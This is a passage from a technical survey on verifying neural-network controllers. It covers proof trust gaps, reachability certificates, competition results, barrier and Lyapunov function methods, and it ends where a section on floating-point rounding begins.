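| Isabelle/HOL | an assumption attached to each theorem that uses it | no |
| Imandra | an axiom | no |

The stored result includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. Where the link exists, Vehicle can use this hash to detect whether the network has changed since Marabou checked it. Isabelle's version makes the dependence easiest to see, because the theorem includes the condition "if the controller satisfies ψ". In Rocq, a reader can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

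Anyone who relies on the final theorem has to trust the following, besides the prover and the model of the plant:

- Marabou's answer, which arrives without a certificate. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof. The verified checker for Marabou's proofs could close this gap, but Vehicle does not yet use it.
- Vehicle's translations, which must give ψ the same meaning in Marabou's queries and in the prover.
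- The numbers supplied from outside, such as the patient's rate constants and the scaling of the network's inputs.
- The match between the network that Marabou analysed and the one that runs, including its rounded arithmetic.

The files printed in Daggitt and colleagues' paper appear to contain a mismatch between translations, although they consider such a mismatch unlikely because the language is small. The crosswind network takes each reading x in the rescaled form (x + 4)/8. The Agda file has this formula, but the Rocq file has x + 4/8. Rocq divides before it adds, so this means x + 0.5, and a reading of 3.25 becomes 3.75 instead of about 0.91. The Rocq axiom is therefore a claim about the network that Marabou did not check. The safety proof still succeeds because it holds for any controller that satisfies the axiom. Daggitt and colleagues argue that translation preserves meaning, but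 their argument does not cover the step that prints the text for each prover.

VerSAILLE uses KeYmaera X to check the envelope, a separate tool to check the network, and a theorem proved on paper to connect the two results. This leaves a different gap, because no program confirms that the formula given to the network verifier is the one the theorem requires. The verdict also depends on the linear verifier nnenum, the solver Z3 and the code that builds the linear enclosures, none of which produces a certificate here.

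## Enclosing every trajectory in continuous time

A machine can be safe at every control step and still crash between two of them. Suppose a vehicle is 1 m from a wall and approaching at 5 m/s, and its controller holds an acceleration of 10 m/s² away from the wall for one second. Its distance from the wall is then

x(t) = 1 - 5t(1 - t).

The distance is 1 m at t = 0 and t = 1, but -0.25 m at t = 0.5. The vehicle passes the wall after about 0.28 s, but a monitor that measures the distance only at the control steps records a safe 1 m both times.

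Extra readings help only when combined with a limit on the vehicle's speed. If it never exceeds 1.9 m/s, two readings of 1 m taken a second apart prove safety, because it cannot travel more than 0.95 m towards the wall and still get back in time. With a limit of 5 m/s, the distance could fall to -1.5 m between the same two readings. The vancomycin proof covered the time between doses with an explicit formula for the drug level, and the highway proof used an invariant that people had found. Reachability analysis can handle plants with neither, because it computes the necessary bounds from the differential equation.

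### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis starts from the set of permitted initial states and moves forward in short time steps. For each step, it computes an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every trajectory throughout the step. If the enclosure contains no bad state, the system is safe during that step. The analysis also encloses the states at the end of the step and starts the next step from that set.

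An enclosure, like the boxes drawn around grid cells, may be too large but never too small. An overlap with the bad set may therefore be a false alarm, so the answer in that case is "unknown".

The excess size grows with the horizon. If a plant follows x' = x, each step of 0.1 s stretches the enclosure's existing width by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105. If each step also adds 0.001 to the width, an enclosure that starts from a single point is 0.016 wide after 1 s, 1.4 after 5 s and 209 after 10 s. An enclosure tight enough for a 5 s requirement can therefore be useless soon afterwards.

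The shape of the stored sets can add error even if the plant doesn't stretch them. Circular motion, for example, rotates a square of states without changing its size, but a tool that stores only boxes parallel to the axes has to draw a new box around the tilted square after every step. With eight steps per turn, the side of the box grows 16-fold in one turn, and with shorter steps the factor rises toward e^(2π), about 535. This is called the wrapping effect, and *Closing the Loop* gives it as the likely reason why its own box-based tool is slower than CORA on problems where a vehicle turns.

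To limit the growth, tools use sets that can tilt or bend, such as zonotopes, or cut the starting set into small boxes and follow each one. The computation needed for cutting grows quickly with the number of variables, as it does when refining a grid.

### A one-step proof for x' = x²

A Taylor model is a polynomial r(z, t) together with an error interval I. It encloses the motion if, for every starting state z and every time t in the step, the true state differs from r(z, t) by an amount in I. Because r depends on z, the model relates each end state to its starting state, so it can represent a set that rotates or bends.

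In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) prove such an enclosure for x' = x², with starting states from 1 to 5/4 and a duration of 1/8. Their candidate is r = z + z²t, with an error between -1/8 and 1/8.

The proof uses the Picard map, the same operation that the extracted Picard solver repeats. It takes any continuous guess f for the trajectory from z and returns the function

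z + ∫₀ᵗ f(s)² ds.

The true trajectory is the one function that the map leaves unchanged. If the map sends every guess inside the enclosure to a function that is also inside, a theorem by Juliusz Schauder guarantees that the enclosure contains an unchanged function. The true trajectory must then be inside the enclosure. The check takes four steps:

1. Write the guess as f = r + e, with e between -1/8 and 1/8. For the permitted starting states and times, r lies between 1 and 3/2.
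2. Square it to get f² = r² + 2re + e². Here 2re lies in [-3/8, 3/8] and e² lies in [0, 1/64], so f² - r² lies in [-3/8, 25/64].
3. Integrate. The integral of r² is z²t + z³t² + z⁴t³/3, and the integral of the rest lies between -3t/8 and 25t/64.
4. Add z and subtract the candidate z + z²t. This leaves z³t² + z⁴t³/3 plus an amount between -3t/8 and 25t/64. For z up to 5/4 and t up to 1/8, the total lies in [-3/64, 21/256], or about -0.047 to 0.082.

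This interval lies inside [-1/8, 1/8], so the enclosure is correct. The proof does not require solving the equation. The exact solution, z/(1 - zt), differs from the candidate by at most 0.037, so the proved bound is valid but loose.

The claim covers a continuum of starting states and times, but the check needs only bounds on a few polynomials over a box. Interval arithmetic can compute these bounds because there is a margin between 21/256 and 1/8. The step must also be short enough. The solution starting from z = 5/4 grows without limit as t approaches 0.8, so no candidate can pass the check for a step of length 1.

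### Certificates for whole runs

Reachability tools that use Taylor models already compute this kind of data at every step. Qian and Platzer save it as a certificate, so the guarantee does not depend on one particular solver, as it does with equation solvers extracted from proofs. A separate checker confirms that

- the first set contains every permitted starting state,
- each step passes the Picard check with a positive margin,
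- the enclosure at the end of each step lies inside the set from which the next step starts,
- every enclosure satisfies the safety condition.

The user writes the safety condition separately, so a reviewer can read the claim without reading the certificate, which may be hundreds of megabytes long.

Qian and Platzer proved that every certificate meeting the Picard conditions corresponds to a proof in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X. The logic has no axiom like Schauder's theorem, so they instead bound the trajectory's rate of change for as long as it stays in the enclosure. Integrating that bound places the trajectory strictly inside the edge, so it can never reach the edge and leave. The argument needs the margin because the trajectory might otherwise touch the edge.

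They wrote two checkers, one in KeYmaera X and one in the proof assistant Lean. The test problems came from the yearly ARCH-COMP comparison and were limited to plants with polynomial equations and no neural network. From runs of three tools (Ariadne, Flow\* and JuliaReach) they extracted 17 certificates. The Lean checker accepted 8, all from Ariadne, and rejected the other 9, of which 4 came from Flow\* and 5 from JuliaReach. These are five of the accepted certificates:

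| Problem | Variables | Time covered | Steps | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 7 | 372 | 6 MiB | 16 s |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 7 | 1,427 | 229 MiB | 399 s |
| Laub–Loomis model, small starting set | 7 | 20 | 217 | 16 MiB | 31 s |
| Laub–Loomis model, ten times wider | 7 | 20 | 329 | 163 MiB | 586 s |
| Robertson reaction, fastest rates | 3 | 40 | 134,888 | 767 MiB | 1,833 s |

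Computation time depends on the time per step as well as the number of steps. The wider Laub–Loomis problem took about 1.8 s per step and the Robertson problem about 0.014 s, partly because the Robertson problem has fewer variables and starts from a single point.

The KeYmaera X checker was far slower. It verified ten steps of the longest Robertson certificate in 517 s, and at that rate the whole certificate would take about 80 days. On most of the other problems it could not finish even one step in a reasonable time. Qian and Platzer attribute the slowness mainly to arithmetic, which KeYmaera X passes to a general-purpose solver.

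The Lean version is faster partly because it runs as compiled code. Qian and Platzer proved in Lean that whenever the checker returns "true", the safety formula is valid. Lean normally checks every step of a proof in its small trusted core. Here it compiles the checker, runs it and accepts the result as an additional axiom, which appears when a user lists the theorem's axioms. The safety proof therefore depends on Lean's compiler being correct, as well as its core.

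### What a rejection means

A rejection shows that the certificate fails the Picard conditions, but the enclosure may still be correct. In the x² example, an error bound of ±0.04 is correct, because the actual error never exceeds 0.037. But the Picard map sends some guesses within 0.04 of the candidate to functions about 0.046 away, so a checker would reject the certificate.

Even so, eight of the nine rejected certificates failed at the very first step, which led Qian and Platzer to look for real errors in the two tools. They found one in each, both on the equation x' = x²:

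- For starting values from 7/8 to 9/8 and a single step of 1/1024, Flow\* returned an upper bound that the exact solution exceeds by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Given a suitably chosen safety limit, it reported "SAFE" although one trajectory breaks the limit.
- For the starting value 1 and a duration of 1/8, the solver library that JuliaReach uses returned an upper bound about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ below the exact value of 8/7. It gave no warning.

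A margin of 0.001 would have covered both errors. But the error could be larger on another problem, so a user cannot choose a margin from these examples. The examples also don't show that any particular published result is wrong.

### Passing sets through the network

With a neural controller, the tool has to alternate between the network and the plant. At each control step, it encloses the outputs that the network can produce for the current set of states. It then encloses the plant's motion over one period, with the network's output held constant at any value in the output enclosure.

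The difficulty is keeping track of which output belongs to which state. When the robot's distance d from the wall is below 5.5 cm, its two-unit network computes the speed v = d/0.22. For distances from 2 to 3 cm, the speeds range from 9.1 to 13.6 cm/s, and after 0.22 s the robot is exactly at the wall in every case. A tool that stores only the two ranges must also include the case of a robot that starts at 2 cm and drives at 13.6 cm/s, so it would report that the robot may end up 1 cm past the wall. Storing v as a linear function of d gives the exact final distance, d - 0.22 × d/0.22 = 0.

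Tools preserve this link in different ways:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both network and plant. A zonotope writes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared factors between -1 and 1, and a polynomial zonotope also allows products of these factors.
- POLAR uses Taylor models for both.
- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.
- CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network, as α,β-CROWN does, and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the plant from Flow\*.
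- Verisig, an older tool, turns the network into part of the plant. The sigmoid function satisfies the differential equation σ' = σ(1 - σ), so a network of sigmoid units can be rewritten as a hybrid system that a plant tool can analyse.

*Closing the Loop* describes a trade-off in how tools represent the network and the plant. With a single representation, a tool can analyse the two together, but it has to analyse the network with methods designed for plants. Separate representations scale to larger networks, but the tool has to translate between them at every control step.

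### Results from the 2026 competition

Four tools took part in the neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP in 2026, which Sasaki and colleagues report. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and so, essentially, were the verdicts. The table gives the time each tool needed to verify some of them:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
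| Car model steering to a target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

The two navigation rows show that training can make a controller much easier to verify. Both networks are the same size, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly for the standard network.

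Accumulated error explains several of the failures. On the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". JuliaReach could verify docking only over half the range of starting velocities. For the quadrotor, it needed a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six variables. CROWN-Reach verified the full quadrotor problem by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces.

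The networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand units, far fewer than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse without a plant. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant causes some of the difficulty. In the cart-pole problem, for instance, the controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 times. CORA verified this problem only with each side of the starting set reduced to 40% of its original length.

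None of these verdicts comes with a checked certificate. CROWN-Reach relies on Flow\* for the plant, and JuliaReach relies on the library in which Qian and Platzer found an error. Ariadne's certificates all passed, but according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), it took part in the category for nonlinear plants and not in the one for neural controllers.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 s, but immrax found a violation under continuous feedback. *Closing the Loop* also lists the requirement as violated when the plant moves in discrete steps. A claim that the pendulum controller is verified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the timing model.

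### Methods that treat time as discrete

Some of the newest methods replace the differential equation with steps of Euler's method. This turns the whole run into one finite calculation, but a guarantee about that calculation does not cover the motion between steps and may not cover the true states at the steps. For x' = x² starting at x = 1, one Euler step of length 1/8 gives 1.125, while the true value is about 1.143.

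*Closing the Loop* uses this simplification to apply branch-and-bound to the closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, joins the copies of the network and plant for all time steps into one graph, then propagates linear bounds through the whole graph, including the plant. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of either a network unit or a state variable from any time step, not just the first.

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 instances in the discrete-time test, compared with 8 for CORA, the next best tool. It certified six of the eight requirements that hold and computed reachable sets for the four systems whose requirements fail. The cruise-control problem took 0.5 s. With the same number of pieces, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set. On these benchmarks the tool never split a network unit, because most of the error came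 from the plant. In the car model, only 7 of the network's 500 units could switch between on and off during the first pass.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by also working backwards. For a safety property, FABRIC first encloses the states that the system can reach in F steps. It then encloses the states from which this network could enter the bad set within the remaining B steps. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the bad set and the last forward set also avoids the backward sets. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC instead needs an underapproximation, a set containing only states from which the system is guaranteed to reach the goal.

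Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so FABRIC uses few of them. For the car model, it combined 47 forward steps with 3 backward steps and proved safety in 409 s with the largest network, compared with 2,928 s for forward analysis alone. On an easier problem, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, it was about three times slower than forward analysis at verifying safety. On a problem of controlling a rigid body's orientation, it was about 1.7 times faster at verifying safety but slower at verifying that the system reaches its goal. One forward run can check both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the car model.

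A user could extend such results to continuous time with extra work. Both methods allow a disturbance in every step, so the user could make it large enough to cover the error of the Euler step. The guarantee would then hold for the true states at the control steps, and a bound on the motion within each step would extend it to the states in between. However, *Closing the Loop* sets the disturbance to zero in most of its benchmarks.

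### Removing the time limit

Every result so far in this section holds only up to a fixed time horizon. One way to remove this limit is to find a set of states to which the system always returns after one control period. A reachability proof for one period then applies to every later period by induction.

Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, bring this argument into differential dynamic logic. A numerical tool proposes a zonotope of state-action pairs, which serves as a control envelope. The proof must establish two facts about any pair in the envelope:

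- throughout the next control period, the state satisfies the safety condition;
- at the end of the period, some action is available that forms a pair in the envelope with the new state.

Hellwig and colleagues prove that these facts imply safety at every instant, with no time limit. Between control steps, the state may leave the set of envelope states if it remains safe. This requirement is less restrictive than an ordinary invariant, including one described by a single function.

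The facts about motion follow from Taylor models. The remaining question is whether one zonotope lies inside another. KeYmaera X's general procedure for real arithmetic is too slow to answer this, so a numerical solver supplies a short certificate. In one dimension, for example, the interval from 1 to 3 has centre 2 and radius 1, and the interval from 0 to 5 has centre 2.5 and radius 2.5. The certificate consists of the ratio of the radii, 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the distance between the centres divided by the larger radius, 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Their sum is 0.6, which is at most 1, so the smaller interval lies inside the larger one. In higher dimensions the numbers become matrices, and the condition includes a small tolerance for the solver's rounding errors.

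The two case studies, a point mass pushed by a force and a simplified jet engine, lack a complete formal proof. Hellwig and colleagues computed Taylor models with proved error bounds, but they checked the containment of the zonotopes by looking at plots, when their theorem could have proved it. The error bounds for the point mass also appear to ignore the disturbance, which can change the velocity by up to 0.1t, while the stated error bound is 0.000001t.

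### A certificate for plant and network together

None of the works cited here provides a checked certificate that covers both a continuous plant and a neural network. The vancomycin and highway proofs cover both, but they rely on a network verifier's result that no independent program checked. Qian and Platzer's certificates cover only the plant, and those that Desmartin and colleagues check for Marabou cover only the network.

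A proof could combine the two kinds of certificate. The network's output stays constant during a control period, so the plant certificate can treat it as an extra variable u with u' = 0, and the equations remain polynomial. A network certificate would then prove the bounds on u for the set of states at the start of the period. The 5 s cruise-control problem has 50 control periods, so it would need at least 50 certificates of each kind, and more if the tool splits the starting set. The existing checkers run in different proof systems, Lean and Imandra, so someone would have to rewrite one of them or trust a link between them.

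A control envelope like that of Hellwig and colleagues would need far fewer certificates. One plant proof covers every control period, and the network only has to output an action within the envelope for each state the envelope covers. Existing network verifiers can check this condition because a zonotope can be described by linear inequalities, though possibly a great many.

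## Finding and checking barrier and Lyapunov functions

People found most of the invariants in the earlier sections by hand. A computer can instead train a function of the state, often a second neural network, and a verifier can then try to prove that the function satisfies a few inequalities. If the proof succeeds, the guarantee holds for all time.

### Inequalities in place of time

A barrier function B gives each state a number, and the states with B = 0 form a border that no run can cross into the unsafe set. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

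- B > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B' < 0 at every state where B = 0.

B' is the rate at which B changes as the plant moves. By the chain rule, it is the gradient of B multiplied by the plant's rate of change, so a program can compute it from the state without solving the differential equation. For a run to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from 0 or below to a positive value. B could not have been falling when it last equalled 0 before the run reached that state, which contradicts the third condition.

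The robot's certificate d - v(ε - t) fails this strict version because its rate of change is exactly 0. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* uses a looser condition, which requires a function h that is non-negative at safe states to satisfy h' ≥ -αh, for some α > 0, wherever h ≥ 0. The robot's certificate meets this condition. Under it, a run that starts with h above 0 keeps h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(-αt), so h never reaches 0.

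A Lyapunov function V proves that the state also settles at an equilibrium, a point where the plant can stay at rest. If the equilibrium is at 0, the conditions are V(0) = 0, with V > 0 and V' < 0 at every other state in some region. Because V keeps falling, any set V ≤ c that lies inside the region is an invariant, and every run that starts in it approaches 0.

A region where the Lyapunov conditions hold need not be invariant. Take x' = -x + 5y, y' = -y and V = x² + 100y² on the square where x and y lie between -1 and 1. V' = -2x² + 10xy - 200y² is negative everywhere except at 0, but a trajectory starting at (1, 1) leaves the square immediately because x' = 4 there. The largest set V ≤ c inside the square has c = 1, and it contains only states with |y| ≤ 0.1.

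### A controller with a known error bound

Consider the plant x' = x + u, which moves away from 0 without control. The control law u = -2x would give x' = -x and bring the state back. Suppose a network verifier has proved only that |u + 2x| ≤ 0.1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. Then u = -2x + e for some error e of at most 0.1 in size, and x' = -x + e. For V = x²,

V' = 2x(-x + e) ≤ -2|x|(|x| - 0.1).

At |x| = 1, V' is at most -1.8, so |x| ≤ 1 is an invariant. V' is negative whenever |x| is above 0.1, so the state moves towards the band |x| ≤ 0.1. From any permitted start, |x(t)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.9e^(-t), which falls to 0.11 within 4.5 s.

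Inside the band the bound on V' is no longer negative, and the state may never reach 0. A network that always outputs -2x + 0.1 satisfies the verified bound, but the state settles at 0.1. Requiring an output of 0 at x = 0 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the network outputs 0 whenever |x| ≤ 0.05, and for larger |x| its output is 0.1 smaller in magnitude than -2x. The plant then follows x' = x near 0, so a small disturbance grows until |x| is close to 0.1.

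None of this matters if the requirement is only |x| ≤ 1. But the calculation assumes that the network updates its output continuously. If the network outputs exactly -2x but holds each output for 1.2 s, every step multiplies x by 2 - e^1.2, or about -1.32, so x alternates in sign and grows in magnitude.

### The region around the equilibrium

Proving convergence is difficult near 0 even when the network's output u is exactly -2x. V' = 2x(x + u) is then -2x², which is 0 at x = 0, so the test V' < 0 fails on any box that contains 0. For x between a and b, with a positive, interval arithmetic gives x + u an upper bound of b - 2a, which is negative only if b is less than 2a. Boxes must therefore get smaller as they approach 0. Ten boxes can cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number can reach 0. A δ-complete solver, which may report a violation when a condition holds by less than δ,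 needs δ below 0.000002 to confirm V' < 0 at x = 0.001.

Tools therefore exclude a small region around the equilibrium from the check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* requires V' ≤ -κV only on the ring c₁ < V ≤ c₂, along with a condition that keeps the state inside the verifier's box. Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. In the worked example, κ = 1 works for |x| between 0.2 and 1, so c₁ = 0.04 and c₂ = 1. V falls at least as fast as e^(-t), so the state enters the set V ≤ 0.04 within ln 25 ≈ 3.2 s.

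Some tools cut out a ball or a box instead, which gives a weaker result than the size of the ball or box suggests. With V = x² + 100y² and a ball of radius 0.01, a run may enter the ball and leave again. It is only guaranteed to stay in the smallest set V ≤ c that contains the ball. Here c = 0.01, so x can still be as large as 0.1.

The tutorial's discrete-time example uses a tolerance in place of a hole. It checks that the next value of V is less than 0.9V + 0.000001. V can then settle anywhere up to 0.00001, so this version doesn't prove convergence to 0 either.

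In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) claim to prove convergence to the equilibrium, but their implementation leaves a gap around it that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction. A gap this small rarely matters to an engineer, and they report that competing tools leave gaps 100 to 10,000 times wider.

Local analysis can close the hole if it uses the slope of the closed loop at 0 as well as bounds on the network's output. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, replace the closed loop near 0 with its linear approximation, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for that, and check that the neglected curvature is too small to matter. Suppose that in the worked example the network outputs 0 at 0, has slope -2 there, and has a second derivative of at most 4 in size for |x| ≤ 0.11. Then x' differs from -x by at most 2x², and

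V' ≤ -2x² + 4|x|³ = -2x²(1 - 2|x|).

This is negative for every nonzero x in the range. The earlier argument shows that the state enters |x| ≤ 0.11, and this one shows that it then converges to 0.

With several variables, the set V ≤ c for the local function may be a long ellipse, so Hu and colleagues also require the cut-out ball to fit inside an ellipse where the local proof holds. Their method falls short of a proof because they estimate the bound on the second derivatives from the largest value at sampled points, and they sample only inside the cut-out ball, although the argument applies the bound in a larger one. A verifier that bounded the second derivatives over the larger ball would fix both problems. ReLU networks need a different local argument because they have no second derivative where a unit switches.

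Barrier functions mostly avoid this difficulty. Their third condition applies only at the border, which is normally far from the equilibrium.

### Training against counterexamples

The usual way to find either kind of function is a loop between training and verification. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the computer trains the controller and V together:

1. Sample states and train both networks, with a penalty wherever an inequality fails or holds by less than a chosen margin.
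2. Search for states that violate the inequalities. One search follows the slope of the penalty uphill, another trains a network to generate bad states, and a third moves a swarm of points towards the worst ones found so far.
3. Add these states to the training data and retrain until the searches find nothing.
4. Run the solver dReal on the whole region outside the hole. If it returns a box with a possible violation, sample states from that box and return to step 1.
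5. If dReal proves the inequalities, carry out the local analysis. If that fails, train again.

The network for V subtracts its own output at 0, so V(0) = 0 holds by construction. If the training margin is too small, dReal may be unable to confirm the inequalities, and if it is too large, the controller has to react so strongly that training may fail.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this loop often needs a specially chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. The paper instead proposes certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training penalty. On a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, the resulting networks were five times faster to verify than those from the counterexample loop.

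### Passing on samples

The loop has to end with a verifier because sampling can miss a violation of any size. Suppose a plant has six variables and the inequality fails in a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range. That region is a millionth of the whole volume, so a million random samples have a 37% chance of missing it. The controller may still steer the plant into that region.

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends the first stage of training when the rate of counterexamples drops below 1% and the number collected has stopped growing. This is a reasonable time to stop training, but it does not show whether the system would reach the states where violations remain.

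Trained functions can fail far more often than that. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) tested a controller and barrier function that an existing method had trained for a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The condition on the barrier function's rate of change held only 45% of the time, although the drone stayed out of the unsafe set 94% of the time. After they retrained both networks on the violations that their monitors recorded, the condition held 90 to 92% of the time and the drone stayed out of the unsafe set about 99% of the time. Yu and colleagues state that the repair does not guarantee correctness. A condition that fails 8% of the time does not prove that the controller is safe, even if the controller has improved.

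### Ways to check the inequalities

A δ-complete solver such as dReal can prove inequalities involving sines, exponentials and tanh units, but only on a bounded region and only where the inequality holds with a margin. According to the α,β-CROWN tutorial, such solvers scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. For discrete-time systems with ReLU networks, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) points to mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's on/off state as a binary variable.

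If the plant and V are polynomials, a sum of squares can prove the inequality up to and including the equilibrium. For x' = -x + x² - x³ and V = x²,

-V' = 2x² - 2x³ + 2x⁴ = 2(x - x²/2)² + (3/2)x⁴.

Squares are never negative, and these two are both 0 at once only at x = 0, so V' < 0 everywhere else. The proof doesn't have to exclude a small region around x = 0, and a checker can confirm it by multiplying out the right-hand side.

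Numerical solvers find such sums by searching for a suitable matrix, but they return rounded numbers. For example, if the correct matrix has rows (2, -1) and (-1, 2), a solver might return 1.9999998 in place of the first 2, and the two sides of the equation would then differ. An exact repair rounds the matrix entries to fractions, adjusts them until the two sides agree exactly, and uses exact arithmetic to check that the matrix still gives a sum of squares. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1, so the proof remains valid after any adjustment whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in absolute value. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0, even a tiny adjustment can make the proof fail. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* formalizes arguments of this kind in Minlog.

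The method has two main limits. The matrix grows quickly, from 15 rows for a general polynomial of degree 4 in four variables to 45 rows in eight. Also, some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane. Yarbrough and colleagues give the example x' = -x + xy and y' = -y, which has the non-polynomial Lyapunov function ln(1 + x²) + y².

Bound propagation works directly on neural networks. α,β-CROWN checks every state in a box, so the user rewrites the ring condition as "V' + κV ≤ 0, or V > c₂, or V < c₁". To bound V', the tool adds the calculation of V's gradient to the network and bounds the result like any other output. The quadrotor stability benchmark in the 2026 verification contest checks this condition on randomly chosen rings. Ladner and colleagues report that the plant is a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations. A proof about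 the equations themselves would also need a bound on the approximation error.

If V is a ReLU network, it is linear on each region where no unit switches. The tool Hyperlyve lists these regions and checks them in parallel. A linear function is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove V > 0. The gradient of V is constant in each region, so only the plant's equations still need bounds. For the system x' = -x + xy, y' = -y, a candidate with eight units split the square into 16 regions, and the tool found violations in ten of them. Yarbrough and colleagues report that it lists regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. They also prove that checking V > 0 is co-NP-complete. A single bad state is a short proof that V fails, but nobody knows of a short proof for every V that passes.

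### Training on sets instead of points

Kranzlmüller and colleagues verify during training instead of in a separate step. At each training step, their tool encloses the values of B over the entire starting and unsafe sets. It also covers the border B = 0 with small zonotopes and encloses B' on each. The penalty depends on the worst value in each enclosure, so a penalty of 0 proves all three conditions.

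They compared the tool with three others on 13 systems, using ten random starting networks for each. The table gives average times for six of the systems, with the success rate where it was below 100%:

| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 6.3 s | 7.7 s |
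| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 25.6 s | 67.8 s |
| Polynomial, curved unsafe set | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) | failed | failed |
| With exponential and sine | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | unsupported | unsupported |
| With sines | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | unsupported | unsupported |

FOSSIL and SynNBC use the counterexample loop, and PRoTECT uses sums of squares. Set-based training succeeded in every run and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems.

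The number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty here. For every system with more than three variables, the trained network was a single linear layer, so the border was a flat surface. Deeper networks on the four-variable system succeeded in only 30 to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. The tool's perfect record therefore depends partly on settings that the team chose for each system.

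In the nine-variable system, one variable rises at a rate of about 1 across a box 0.6 wide, so every run leaves the box within 0.62 time units. The certificate doesn't cover what happens afterwards. None of the 13 plants has a neural controller, so the times don't show how the method would perform on a closed loop with one.

### Checking only the states ahead

A function that is too large to verify in advance may still be useful if a monitor checks it where the machine is about to go. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that this is a much smaller task. A single path through a grid over six variables needs only about 100 points, compared with 10¹² for the whole grid.

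At each reading, their monitor uses the plant model and the limits on the control input to compute a set containing every state the plant could reach within a chosen lookahead time. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, the plant is safe for that time whether or not the barrier function is valid. Otherwise, the monitor finds a nearby part of the border B = 0 and checks the barrier conditions there and in the neighbouring regions within reach. A failed check triggers a warning or a fallback action.

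The machine keeps moving while the monitor computes, so to guarantee safety for a time h, the monitor must look ahead by h plus two reading intervals and finish each check within one interval.

The case study is a satellite approaching another in orbit, with three position and three velocity variables and a control interval of 100 ms. Verifying the whole barrier function in advance took 50 s for a network with two layers of 8 units and 253 s for one with four layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, verification had not finished after two hours. The monitor added less than 16 ms per step on average, even with a lookahead of 200 steps (20 s).

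This average is well within the control interval, but the soundness theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average cannot establish. Henzinger and colleagues note that each check takes more work when the satellite is near the border, where a late answer would also do the most harm.

The monitor detects more violations with a longer lookahead. For a 16-layer network that static verification had already found invalid, it reported violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 40-step lookahead and in 181 with a 200-step one. These are violations of the barrier conditions, not collisions, so an invalid function can still be adequate along many paths. The monitor does not prove that the fallback can still keep the satellite safe when a warning comes.

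## Carrying a real-number proof over to machine arithmetic

The inequality 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 is true for real numbers and false in double precision, the usual 64-bit number format. Double precision stores a number as a whole number of up to 53 bits times a power of two, so it cannot hold 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly. The computer rounds all three, then rounds the sum. It gets 0.30000000000000004 on the left, which is larger than its stored value for 0.3.

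Most of the network proofs described so far assume that the network computes with real numbers. Rounding can undermine such a proof in two ways. The verifier may round during its own calculations and prove something false. Even if the verifier avoids this error, the deployed network rounds at every step, so it computes a different function from the one in the proof.

### When the verifier rounds

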